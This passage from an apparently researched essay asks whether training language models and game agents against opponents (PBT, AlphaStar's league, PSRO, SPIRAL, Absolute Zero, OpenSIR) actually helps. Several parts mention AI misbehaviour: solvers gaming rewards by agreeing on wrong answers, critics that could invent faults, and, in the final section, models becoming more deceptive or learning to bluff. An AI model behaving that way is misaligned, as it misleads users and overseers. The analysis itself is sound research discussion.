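1. **Step.** Train the network's weights in the usual way, using the member's own settings.
2. **Evaluate.** Measure the score the developer cares about, which can differ from the quantity that training improves directly. For translation, the researchers used BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.
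3. **Exploit.** Once the member has trained for long enough since its last change, compare it with the others. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
4. **Explore.** Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random, and go back to training.

Suppose a population has four members, the learning rate is the only setting, and the bottom quarter copies the top quarter:

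| Member | Score | Learning rate | What happens | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.0010 | keeps training | 0.0010 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.0005 | keeps training | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.0020 | keeps training | 0.0020 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.0040 | copies A, then multiplies the learning rate by 1.2 | 0.0012 |

D now also scores 0.80, and its old weights are gone. A and D continue from the same weights at different learning rates, so later comparisons help show which rate works better at this stage. In this way PBT finds a schedule of settings that changes during training, whereas an ordinary search looks for one fixed set.

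Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with a random search over settings that used the same number of models. PBT raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 tasks in a 3D game world, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. For English-to-German translation, they compared PBT with settings that people had already tuned at length, and the BLEU score rose only from 22.30 to 22.65. PBT found a learning-rate schedule much like the hand-tuned one.

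Population-based training (PBT) is greedy because it judges members by their current scores. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, showed how this can go wrong on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a network's score at once, so PBT favoured members that had lowered it early, but good schedules keep the rate high for much of training. Networks trained on PBT's schedules classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

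The remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. It still ranks the members of one group by current score. In each of the other groups, it trains copies of the members with the next group's settings and ranks the members by how fast their copies improve. A network with a lower score can therefore survive if it has more room to improve. This raised the result to 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned schedule.

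### Rivals for a place

If D had scored 0.71 in the example, C would have come last and had its weights replaced, even though its own score was still 0.70. One member can therefore lose its place because another does well. But the members never interact and all take the same fixed test, so C cannot keep its place by lowering D's score. Its training doesn't push it to do so either, because the updates contain no information about its rank. The rivalry comes entirely from the copying rule, and would disappear if the developer stopped copying and let all four models finish training.

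FIRE PBT tests this point more strictly because its fitness scores are relative. In most groups, a member's fitness is the sum of the differences between its best score and each other member's, measured over comparable stretches of training. A member that improves quickly therefore lowers the other members' fitness. But each network learns only from labelled images, and fitness affects only which networks the program copies.

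It is also unclear what a member loses. Jaderberg and colleagues write that all members benefit from copying, because a lucky discovery by one agent soon spreads to the rest. This makes sense if a member is a running process that can receive new weights, but if a member is a particular set of weights, D gained nothing because it no longer exists.

One of the 2017 experiments tuned a population of 45 generative adversarial networks. Each member was a pair of networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. The two are opponents because the generator does better when the discriminator misclassifies its images. But networks from different pairs were never set against each other, and a pair that copied another copied both networks.

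PBT resembles natural selection, which also works through differences in success. Ecologists distinguish between competing by using up a shared resource, as when one deer eats grass that another needs, and competing by interfering directly, as when one bird drives another from a nest. In plain PBT, members of the population don't interfere with each other. The limited number of places in the population is a little like a limited resource, but a program assigns the places, whereas deer eat the grass themselves.

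A closer comparison is a breeder who keeps hens in separate pens and breeds from the best layers. No hen can affect another's egg count. If the breeder moves them into one pen, a hen can also rise in the ranking by keeping the others away from the food. The same selection rule may then select for aggression as well as laying.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes Tierra, an early simulation in which self-copying programs shared one memory and competed for processor time. Parasites evolved there, although nobody had written a reward for exploiting other programs. Selection can therefore favour harming others without any such reward, but only if the members of a population can affect each other, and plain PBT gives them no way to do so.

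### Attempts that share an average

GRPO, an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares a language model's attempts at the same problem and can look even more like a contest. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The advantages in a group always add to zero because each measures a reward's distance from the group's average. If the third attempt had also succeeded, the advantages of the first two would have fallen from 1 to about 0.58.

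But the payoffs are the rewards, not the advantages, and the rewards add up to 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. All four attempts can earn a reward of 1 if the model learns to solve the problem reliably. The model also writes each attempt without seeing the others, so no attempt can make another fail.

*Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others. A success in the example then gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a failure gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Subtracting the whole group's average, ½, and multiplying by 4/3 gives the same numbers. An attempt cannot influence the average of the others, so subtracting that average leaves the incentives unchanged, as with the bonuses added to matching pennies earlier.

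GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping this step, which would make the advantages +0.5 and −0.5. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this division changes the training objective, but the baseline does not. The division changes how much each problem counts in training, but it doesn't let the attempts interact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the other attempts an answer's "peers", which is a better word than "rivals".

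Some newer methods make the reward itself depend on the other attempts. *ArenaRL* (2026) is designed for open-ended tasks, where scoring each answer separately is unreliable. In its simplest version, a judge compares every pair of attempts, and an attempt's score is the share of the others it beats. With four attempts and no ties, the scores are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which always add up to 2. If all four improve equally, no score changes. In *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a judge picks a fixed number of winners from each group to advance to the next round. *Reasoning Arena* also ranks attempts by tournament, in groups where the verifier's rewards do not distinguish between them.

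Under ArenaRL's simplest rule, scoring is constant-sum across the attempts, but an attempt can beat the others only if the judge rates it a better answer. It can't interfere with them the way a chess player can block an opponent's move. As in chess self-play, one set of weights learns from all the wins and losses. The model can keep improving while the average score in every group stays at one half.

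### Thirty agents that play capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) combined PBT with a game between the members. The game was capture the flag, in which each team tries to take the other's flag and carry it back to its own base. The researchers trained 30 agents in games of two against two on new, procedurally generated maps. They drew both teams from the population and favoured players of similar skill, so two agents could be partners in one game and opponents in the next.

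Agents that received a reward only for winning or losing a game learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. Training then worked at two levels:

- Reinforcement learning changed an agent's weights to earn more internal reward.
- PBT changed the internal rewards to make the agent win more often. It used Elo ratings to estimate how two copies of one agent would do against two copies of another. With a threshold of 70% for this estimate, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's weights, internal rewards and settings, and sometimes altered a copied value by 20%.

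Here selection made the training more competitive. The two teams' internal rewards don't have to be opposed. If agents were rewarded only for picking up flags, for example, both teams could earn high rewards in the same game. But PBT kept the internal rewards of agents that won more often, and one team can win only if the other loses. During training, the reward for picking up the flag shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled.

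The agents also compete for places, and each can affect the others' chances of keeping theirs. An agent's rating depends on its results against other members, so it can fall behind because the others have learned to beat it. In plain PBT, a member's score does not change when the others improve.

The trained agents did well against people and alongside them. A team of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a team of two human players. Two professional games testers won only 25% of games on new maps, even after practising against a pair of agents for 12 hours. Part of the agents' advantage came from accuracy, since they hit 80% of their tagging shots and people hit 48%. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

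### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players build economies and armies in real time, and each sees only part of what the other is doing. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. To deal with this, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Twelve agents learned at the same time, starting from networks that imitated human players. Frozen copies of these agents regularly joined the league as further opponents, and after 44 days it had almost 900 players.

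Every agent earned +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The three kinds of agent differed in whom they played and in when they went back to their starting weights:

| Agents | Opponents | Purpose | Return to starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | current main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and past main exploiters or players they can no longer beat (15%) | to beat everyone | never |
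| 3 main exploiters | the main agents, including earlier versions | to find weaknesses in the main agents | whenever the league saves a copy |
| 6 league exploiters | all saved players | to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat | 25% of the time when the league saves a copy |

The main agents play most often against the saved players they are least likely to beat. If an agent beats a player with probability x, that player is selected with a weight of (1 − x) raised to some power. Suppose the power is 1 and the agent beats three saved players in 100%, 80% and 40% of games. The weights are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent never meets the first player, and meets the second in 25% of these games and the third in 75%.

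A main exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of its games against a current main agent plays some of its games against older versions of that agent. Each older version is weighted by x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's win rate against it, which favours opponents of about the exploiter's own strength. Rutherford and colleagues used the same formula to pick mazes by learnability. The league is therefore also a curriculum, with opponents in place of tasks.

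DeepMind's article *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in the player's game, and concludes that "playing to win is insufficient". The comparison explains why the developers added exploiters, but not what an exploiter's reward encourages. A main exploiter earns +1 for beating a main agent and −1 for losing to it, so their interests are completely opposed in every game. The exploiter gains nothing when the main agent gets stronger. The main exploiters' results got worse during training, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust.

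The exploiters help because of how the developers arranged the league. An exploiter can specialise in one weakness because it doesn't have to beat everyone. The league then saves the exploiter, and the main agent has to keep playing it until the weakness is gone. In a smaller experiment on one map, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. On the usual Elo scale, the 284-point gain corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the weaker version. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later made the exploiters better at finding weaknesses by giving them particular goals.

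The league is almost the reverse of plain PBT. Its members play against each other, but none loses its place for a low score. A main exploiter returns to its starting weights after it succeeds in beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit if it has not.

### Policy-space response oracles

Vinyals and colleagues relate the league to a more general scheme, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO keeps a growing list of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

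1. Play the listed policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new policy for each player to do as well as possible against the others' mixtures.
4. Add the new policies to the lists.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both lists contain only "always rock". The best reply is paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat this mixture, so the search ends. Another version of PSRO replies only to the newest policy, which would have led from scissors back to rock. Fictitious play is a version that gives all earlier policies equal weight.

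The other players in the list are there to stop a policy from fitting the habits of one partner or opponent. Lanctot and colleagues measured this problem in a game of laser tag, where an agent earns a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. Two agents that had trained together earned a combined 30.4 points per game. Agents paired from separate runs of the same training earned 20.0, a loss of 34.2%. A faster, approximate form of PSRO cut the loss to 5.5%, and on a larger map it cut the loss from 71.7% to 15.0%.

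The players don't need to have opposed interests. The researchers also used the method on a task where both agents earn a point once both have reached their destinations, which makes them partners. PSRO is a way of choosing whom to train with, and only the payoffs of the game determine whether the training is competitive. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) applies PSRO to policies that language models generate as code.

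### Programs that language models evolve

Language models can also improve programs by a kind of evolution. The model rewrites a program, a test scores the new version, and the system keeps the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve, which Kumar and colleagues cite as an example, has used this method to find better algorithms for multiplying matrices and to improve chip designs and schedules. In such tasks a program's fitness doesn't depend on the other programs, since a fast algorithm doesn't make another one slower. The candidates are therefore in the same position as the members in plain PBT.

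In Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues made fitness depend on opponents. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A battle between N warriors is worth N points, spread evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment split that moment's points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The total is always 2 unless both crash before the end, so the battle is very nearly constant-sum.

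In each round, a language model produces new warriors, and each one fights the champions of earlier rounds, whose code no longer changes. New warriors from the same round don't fight each other. They compete only for places in an archive, which keeps the best warrior found for each combination of memory use and number of processes. A warrior's fitness therefore stays the same within a round and changes only when a new champion joins the opponents. Similarly, teachers in PopuLoRA set problems for students but lose their places to other teachers.

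Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. Evolving over many rounds produced warriors that did better against human-written warriors they had not faced during evolution. Evolving each warrior against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions by 77%.

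The researchers also suggest a version in which many agents evolve at the same time in a shared world. A warrior could then fight the same programs it competes with for a place in the population, and could keep its place by crashing them, much as a hen in a shared pen can gain by driving the others from the food.

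## Do the gains come from the opponent or from well-chosen difficulty?

A program that trains against earlier champions gets other benefits from them besides rivalry. *GameSmith* gives three reasons for training language models on two-player zero-sum games: a program decides who won, the supply of games is unlimited, and the opponent improves along with the learner. None of this strictly requires a rival, since a program can also check maths answers or generate puzzles, and a teacher can set harder exercises as a pupil improves. Researchers would have to remove the opponent and keep everything else the same to find out what it adds. Few experiments do exactly that, but several change one part of the training at a time.

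### Learning to reason from games

The best case for the opponent comes from SPIRAL, in which Liu and colleagues used self-play on three simple text games, including poker. They tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which contains a game. For comparison, they trained the same starting models to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The average scores were:

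| Starting model | Before training | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play helped all five models and beat imitation each time, and poker alone took the first model to 43.4%. However, besides adding an opponent, self-play lets a model learn from its own successes and mistakes, while imitation has it learn from another model's games. Reinforcement learning on single-player puzzles would also let a model learn from its own successes and mistakes.

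Liu and colleagues also kept the reinforcement learning and changed the opponent. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. The learner improved for a while against two fixed language models, then levelled off, and it gained less on the benchmarks than with self-play. The researchers conclude that a learner needs an opponent that keeps improving, because the learner can learn to exploit the habits of a fixed one.

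Their evidence for exploitation is that the win rate against one of the fixed models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from zero to 37.5% and then to 62.5%. But a learner that was really getting better at the games would also win more often. The opponent had also not become too easy to learn from. If the learning signal is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the win rate, as in the Elo model, a win rate of 62.5% still gives 94% of the maximum signal. The signal could be weaker if the learner was winning nearly every round of one game and losing nearly every round of another.

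The results support training against an opponent that improves along with the learner, but they cannot show that the payoffs have to be opposed, because every version of this experiment used the same zero-sum games. A cooperative version would test that, and Liu and colleagues suggest cooperative games as future work.

They also used another language model to label the reasoning, to see what carried over from games to maths. Late in training, the model worked through cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. Working through cases helps against an opponent, but it would help just as much with a logic puzzle. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that a reward for winning can also teach rules such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside the game.

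*GameSmith* makes it possible to compare imitating games with playing them. A language model wrote 26 new games, which the researchers added to SPIRAL's three. The student first imitated games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, then played against its own copy. Other students imitated the same teacher's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks:

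| Starting model | Before training | Imitating solutions to ordinary problems | Imitating games | Imitating games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation accounts for 17.0 points of the improvement and self-play for 2.4. A student that imitates has no opponent and learns from the teacher's written reasoning. When the researchers kept the moves but removed the reasoning, the score fell to 28.8%, far below its starting point.

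Ordinary problems produced most of the same gain, so the reasoning did not have to be about a contest. Games were better training material for three of the four models, by 1.7 to 3.3 points, but ordinary problems were better for Mistral-Nemo by 5.8 points. On Qwen3-4B-Base, games even led to better results in mathematics (45.7% compared with 40.6%), although 43% of the ordinary problems came from maths competitions. This may be partly because many of the new games use arithmetic to score hands and inventories, which a single-player game could also do.

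An evenly matched opponent does not guarantee progress. In *GameSmith*, the student has a live opponent only in the self-play stage, and the gain from that stage depended heavily on the method used to estimate the result each seat should expect. Switching from *GameSmith*'s new method to SPIRAL's, with the same games, starting point and form of self-play, cut the gain from 2.4 points to 0.2. In SPIRAL, removing the separate baseline for each seat cut maths accuracy from 35% to 12%.

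It is also unclear whether the 2.4 points required an opponent. The researchers did not give the students that had learned from ordinary problems an equal amount of reinforcement learning on such problems. They did test variety by increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 while keeping the number of recorded games fixed. This raised the score after imitation from 59.1% to 63.5%, a larger gain than self-play added.

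Training without an opponent can also transfer to maths. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on constraint puzzles, where the solver must satisfy a set of stated conditions. This stage of training included no maths, but the share of problems in a hard olympiad collection that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Liu and colleagues also cite ViGaL, where reinforcement learning on single-player visual games improved mathematical reasoning. An opponent might still have made either system better.

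### Taking away the proposer's reward

When one role writes tasks for another, researchers can stop rewarding the task-writer and see how much of the gain remains. Full training raised Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter model from an average of 39.8% to 46.8% on coding and mathematics, a gain of 7.0 points. When its developers trained only the solver role, the gain was still 5.6 points, even though the proposer earned nothing from the solver's failures. The same network still wrote the tasks, though, so the tasks could change as it learned to solve them.

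Two other changes lowered the average more. It fell to 43.8% when the proposer worked from a fixed prompt, without seeing examples of earlier tasks, and to 43.3% when the developers used only tasks in which the solver predicts a program's output. The variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than the proposer's reward.

Chae and colleagues still trained the proposer but replaced Absolute Zero's reward with R-Zero's, which peaks at a solve rate of one half, so the proposer's and solver's rewards rise together over a wider range of solve rates. Final accuracy on the validation tasks fell by 2%. This is a small difference in one system, but it does not support the idea that aiming for a solve rate of one half is always best.

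Training the task-writer made a much larger difference in *OpenSIR* (Kwan, Leang and colleagues, 2025), which used one model as both teacher and student in mathematics, starting from the single problem "What is 1+1?". The teacher gets a higher reward for problems that are unlike its earlier ones, that lead to long solutions, and that the student answers consistently about 70% of the time. Training raised a small Llama model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 25.58% to 29.57%. When the researchers froze the teacher in its original state and trained only the student, the average was 25.89%, so almost all of the gain disappeared.

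This does not mean that the student needed a rival. The difficulty part of the teacher's reward rises with the student's consistency up to 70% and falls only above that level. The frozen teacher was also worse at controlling difficulty. The student's solve rate averaged 65% with the frozen teacher and 72% with the trained one, and it varied about four times as much over training with the frozen teacher.

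The frozen teacher may also have kept writing unsound problems. During full training, human judges found fewer than half of the earliest problems valid, but 47 of the 50 they checked at the end. Training without a teacher on either of two fixed collections, each of about 7,500 human-written problems, gave an average of 27.47% or 28.27%. Both are better than the frozen teacher's result, so its problems probably did more harm than the lack of adaptation alone would explain.

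Kwan and colleagues tested soundness and variety separately:

| Version of OpenSIR | Average maths score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.58% |
| Full method | 29.57% |
| No reward for variety | 26.84% |
| Rewards problems with solve rates down to 30%, instead of 50% | 27.81% |
| Rewards problems with solve rates down to 10% | 25.97% |

Allowing lower solve rates produced harder problems, but many of them were probably broken. The student's majority answer serves as the answer key, and as the minimum solve rate fell from 50% to 10%, the share of these answers that matched those of GPT-5, a much stronger model, fell from 71% to 42%. A proposer rewarded whenever the solver fails would tend to produce such broken problems. Without the reward for variety, the number of different mathematical concepts in the problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328.

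### Adaptive difficulty with no rival

In *Question Begets Question*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the difficulty of problems without rewarding the model that wrote them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition, written by a fixed outside model, GPT-5-mini.

Their method starts with problems that the learner solves in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. GPT-5-mini writes variants of each one, for example by asking for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle instead of its area. The learner attempts the variants and trains on 300 of them, mostly those it solves about half the time. Variants that it then solves in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts become the starting points, or seeds, for the next round. Over 20 rounds, this produces 6,000 problems.

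The researchers tested each version on the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 competitions:

| Training | Share of attempts correct |
|---|---|
| Original model | 5.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,005 past competition problems | 11.53% |
| The same, then about 5,000 ordinary variants of those problems | 12.05% |
| The 6,000 problems from the new method, shuffled | 14.44% |
| The same 6,000 problems in their original order | 16.46% |
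| New method, with seeds solved in 1 to 7 of 16 attempts | 11.35% |
| New method, with seeds solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts | 11.91% |

The two versions with the same 6,000 problems come closest to isolating adaptive difficulty, because they also had the same starting model and number of updates, and neither had an opponent. Keeping the problems in the order that had matched the learner's progress added 2.0 points compared with shuffling them. The shuffled version still scored 2.4 points higher than the ordinary variants, perhaps because its problems were more diverse.

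The version with harder seeds seemed better at first, reaching 14.17% halfway through training, but it then lost the whole advantage. The 8-to-15 rule applies to the seeds, and the problems used for training had solve rates closer to one half, so the rule doesn't imply that learners should practise mainly on problems they nearly always solve.

The differences are less certain than the reported precision implies. The researchers repeated the test three times on each trained model, but a new training run could have given different results, and 60 problems is a small sample. Still, the results agree with the experiment on robot navigation and mazes, in which a program that sampled levels by learnability did well without an adversary. Both methods chose tasks near the edge of the learner's ability, and neither included an opponent that gained when the learner failed.

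### Checking which tasks get in

A task at the right difficulty is of little use if it has no definite answer. In a larger experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, Pu and colleagues varied the rewards and the filter separately. The collapse occurred when they stopped filtering out Python programs that crashed or gave varying outputs. In every run, the proposer earned more when the solver's measured accuracy was lower.

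The researchers measured this accuracy against either the program's real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The solver's reward depended on either the correct answer or how many of its attempts agreed.

They repeated the experiment in a much simpler language, with 15 operations on two whole numbers, where every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its answer. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the simple language. The final results were:

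| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Correct answer | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Correct answer | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Correct answer | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
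| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the model learned only with the filter on, whatever the rewards. With the filter on, rewarding correct answers instead of agreement added only 4 points. The filter checks whether a question has a stable answer, not whether the solver is right, and this was enough to stop the solver from settling on a shared mistake.

The exception was the simple language, where the two unfiltered runs that rewarded correct answers stayed close to their starting scores. With 150 test questions, chance alone produces errors of about 4 points, so scores of 50% and 58% are both compatible with no change. The simple language excludes some programs that a filter would have to remove in Python, such as those whose outputs depend on how the computer happens to order a set or display a decimal. It cannot stop a solver from earning its reward by agreeing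 with itself, and both runs with that reward got worse.

A filter can also fail gradually. In further Python runs that rewarded agreement, Pu and colleagues let some of the invalid programs through. Accuracy was 67% with a strict filter and 65% when a fifth of the invalid programs got through, but below 1% when two fifths did. The training data showed signs of trouble earlier, as the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44 with a leak of only 5%.

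However, single runs may vary a lot. A run with a 5% leak from the start kept an accuracy of about 67%, while a run with strict filtering for the first 150 steps and a 5% leak afterward fell to 48% by step 500. The early strict filtering seems unlikely to have caused the drop.

The proposer was rewarded when the solver failed in all these runs, so rivalry was present both when training worked and when it collapsed. Rivalry is therefore not enough, but it may still be necessary, because no run rewarded the proposer when the solver succeeded. A strict filter has limits too, because late in training it let fewer than 1% of proposals into the training set, and learning stopped once the solver had used up the stored problems.

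### New ability, or existing ability used more reliably?

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more often finds solutions it already found occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

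1 − (1 − p)^k.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2% before training, and in 90% and 0% afterward. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 26% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, the original model almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, so it averages 93%. The trained model still can't solve B, so it averages 50%.

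Chae and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern in Absolute Zero. The trained models did better than the original ones when given few attempts but worse when given many. The disadvantage with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that self-play made the models more reliable without clearly adding or removing ability.

They also give a formal argument that this kind of training cannot produce solutions to which the original model assigns no probability, because it can only reinforce answers that the model tries. In practice, a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so the limit depends on which solutions the model samples during training, and this can change. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, each of which the model takes 1% of the time. It then finds the whole solution once in 10,000 attempts on average.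 If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, it finds the solution once in four. A good curriculum can therefore make a solution appear often enough to be reinforced, with or without an opponent.

Bao and colleagues report that on 499 competition problems their model had failed in all 16 attempts before the curriculum, it later succeeded in 5.3% of its attempts. But a model with a true success rate of 2% on a problem would also fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time, so some of these problems may already have been within its reach. The model had also been trained to imitate written solutions to most of the 499 problems during its initial training.

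The constraint-puzzle result is harder to explain by greater reliability alone, because the number of problems the model solved within 32 attempts more than doubled. But the model had been trained to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and imitation can teach a model methods it would not have found by itself.

The starting model also matters. Absolute Zero reports average gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. But when Kwan and colleagues applied Absolute Zero and R-Zero to Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, its average maths score fell by 2.0 and 2.7 points respectively. OpenSIR raised it by 2.4 points. The large gains reported for less trained models may therefore partly reflect abilities that any suitable practice would have brought out.

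Self-play is not always limited to what a model can already do. AlphaZero started with random play and improved well beyond it, but it trained far longer on a single game, used look-ahead search to improve on its first choice of move, and had rules that determined every result without error.

### Is human data a ceiling?

Many researchers hope that self-play will take models beyond what they can learn from people. Kwan and colleagues write that dependence on human-annotated data may limit models to human-level performance. They cite Edward Hughes and colleagues, who argue that superhuman AI requires systems that keep producing new things to learn from. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton make a similar case in their essay on the "era of experience", in which AI systems would learn mainly by acting and observing the results. Joel Leibo and colleagues use "autocurriculum"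 for the challenges that arise when agents keep adapting to each other, whether they compete or cooperate.

Most steps in this argument do not need an opponent. A model that only imitates human solutions has no examples of anything better, but it can get past that limit by trying its own solutions if it has a reliable way to check them. People can still supply the problems, because they can state problems they cannot solve. For instance, a mathematician can write down a conjecture that nobody has proved, and a program such as Lean can check any proof a model finds.

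Once human-written problems run out or become too easy, a model can write new ones itself, as Absolute Zero does. So far, such problems have been roughly as useful as human ones. Absolute Zero averaged 46.8%, slightly below the 48.6% that another group reached by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 57,000 human-written problems. On a Llama model, Absolute Zero averaged 19.2%, compared with 20.5% for training on human-written maths problems. These results show that a model can do without human-written exercises at this stage of training, but not that its own exercises improve it more than human-written ones do. The models had also learned from human text before this training.

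The new problems must then keep changing as the learner improves. An improving opponent can supply such problems, but so can a teacher with no stake in the result, like the one Bao and colleagues used. Either approach may eventually stop working. OpenSIR's progress levelled off despite its reward for variety, and Kwan and colleagues suggest it may need to explore more than one subject.

An opponent is essential when the value of an answer depends on what somebody else does. A chess move is good or bad because of the replies it allows, so a player cannot learn to judge moves without considering an opponent's best play. The correctness of a proof doesn't depend on a reply, so an opponent is one possible source of practice among several.

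### Where competition may still be useful

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said self-play was appealing because it could create models from computation alone, which would be valuable if data were the main bottleneck. But he considered the older kind of self-play, in which agents compete with each other, "too narrow". In his view, it develops skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy, and is useful to developers who care about those skills.

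SPIRAL is evidence against the strictest version of this view, because its models improved at mathematics by playing simple games. Yet the results with puzzles and ordinary reasoning problems suggest that the improvement came from practice in careful reasoning, which many other tasks also provide. If so, Sutskever could be right about what models learn from competition itself, even though they can learn more than that from competitive games.

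Sutskever added that self-play was being used in a different form, such as debate, prover-verifier training and language-model judges with an incentive to find mistakes. In debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. In prover-verifier training, one model writes solutions and another learns to tell good ones from bad. Liu and colleagues cite a prover-verifier experiment that made a model's answers easier to follow.

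The opponent in these systems looks for faults in an answer, while the proposer in Absolute Zero writes harder questions. An opponent could be most valuable for tasks that no program can check, such as judging a long argument, where a critic rewarded for finding faults may catch what a reader would miss. But the reward has to depend on whether the fault is real. A critic rewarded just for persuading a judge who cannot tell could learn to invent faults, much as the unfiltered solvers learned to agree on wrong answers.

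Sutskever also suggested that competition could make AI systems more varied. If several agents work on the same problem and can see each other's approaches, each has a reason to try something different. Variety mattered in OpenSIR, Absolute Zero and *GameSmith*, but their developers obtained it without this kind of competition. Kwan and colleagues, for example, rewarded the teacher for writing problems unlike its earlier ones.

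## Does training against an opponent change how a model behaves elsewhere?

A model that learns to reason by playing poker might also learn to bluff in other settings. Practice at games has improved language models' mathematics, so harmful habits could also spread beyond the game. In several experiments, language models became more deceptive as researchers refined them to win over an audience or a client. None of these experiments isolates the effect of having an opponent, and in one of them false claims increased even though the model had no rival.

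### The case for worrying

In a zero-sum game with hidden information, honesty is often a losing strategy. If a poker player bets only on strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold whenever it bets. Reinforcement learning makes winning moves more probable, and bluffs often win. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that cooperation offers no benefit in a two-player zero-sum game. A model that trains only on such games gets a lot of practice at misleading the other player and none at finding a deal that suits both. If it learns to treat others this way in general, it might also mislead users or other AI systems.

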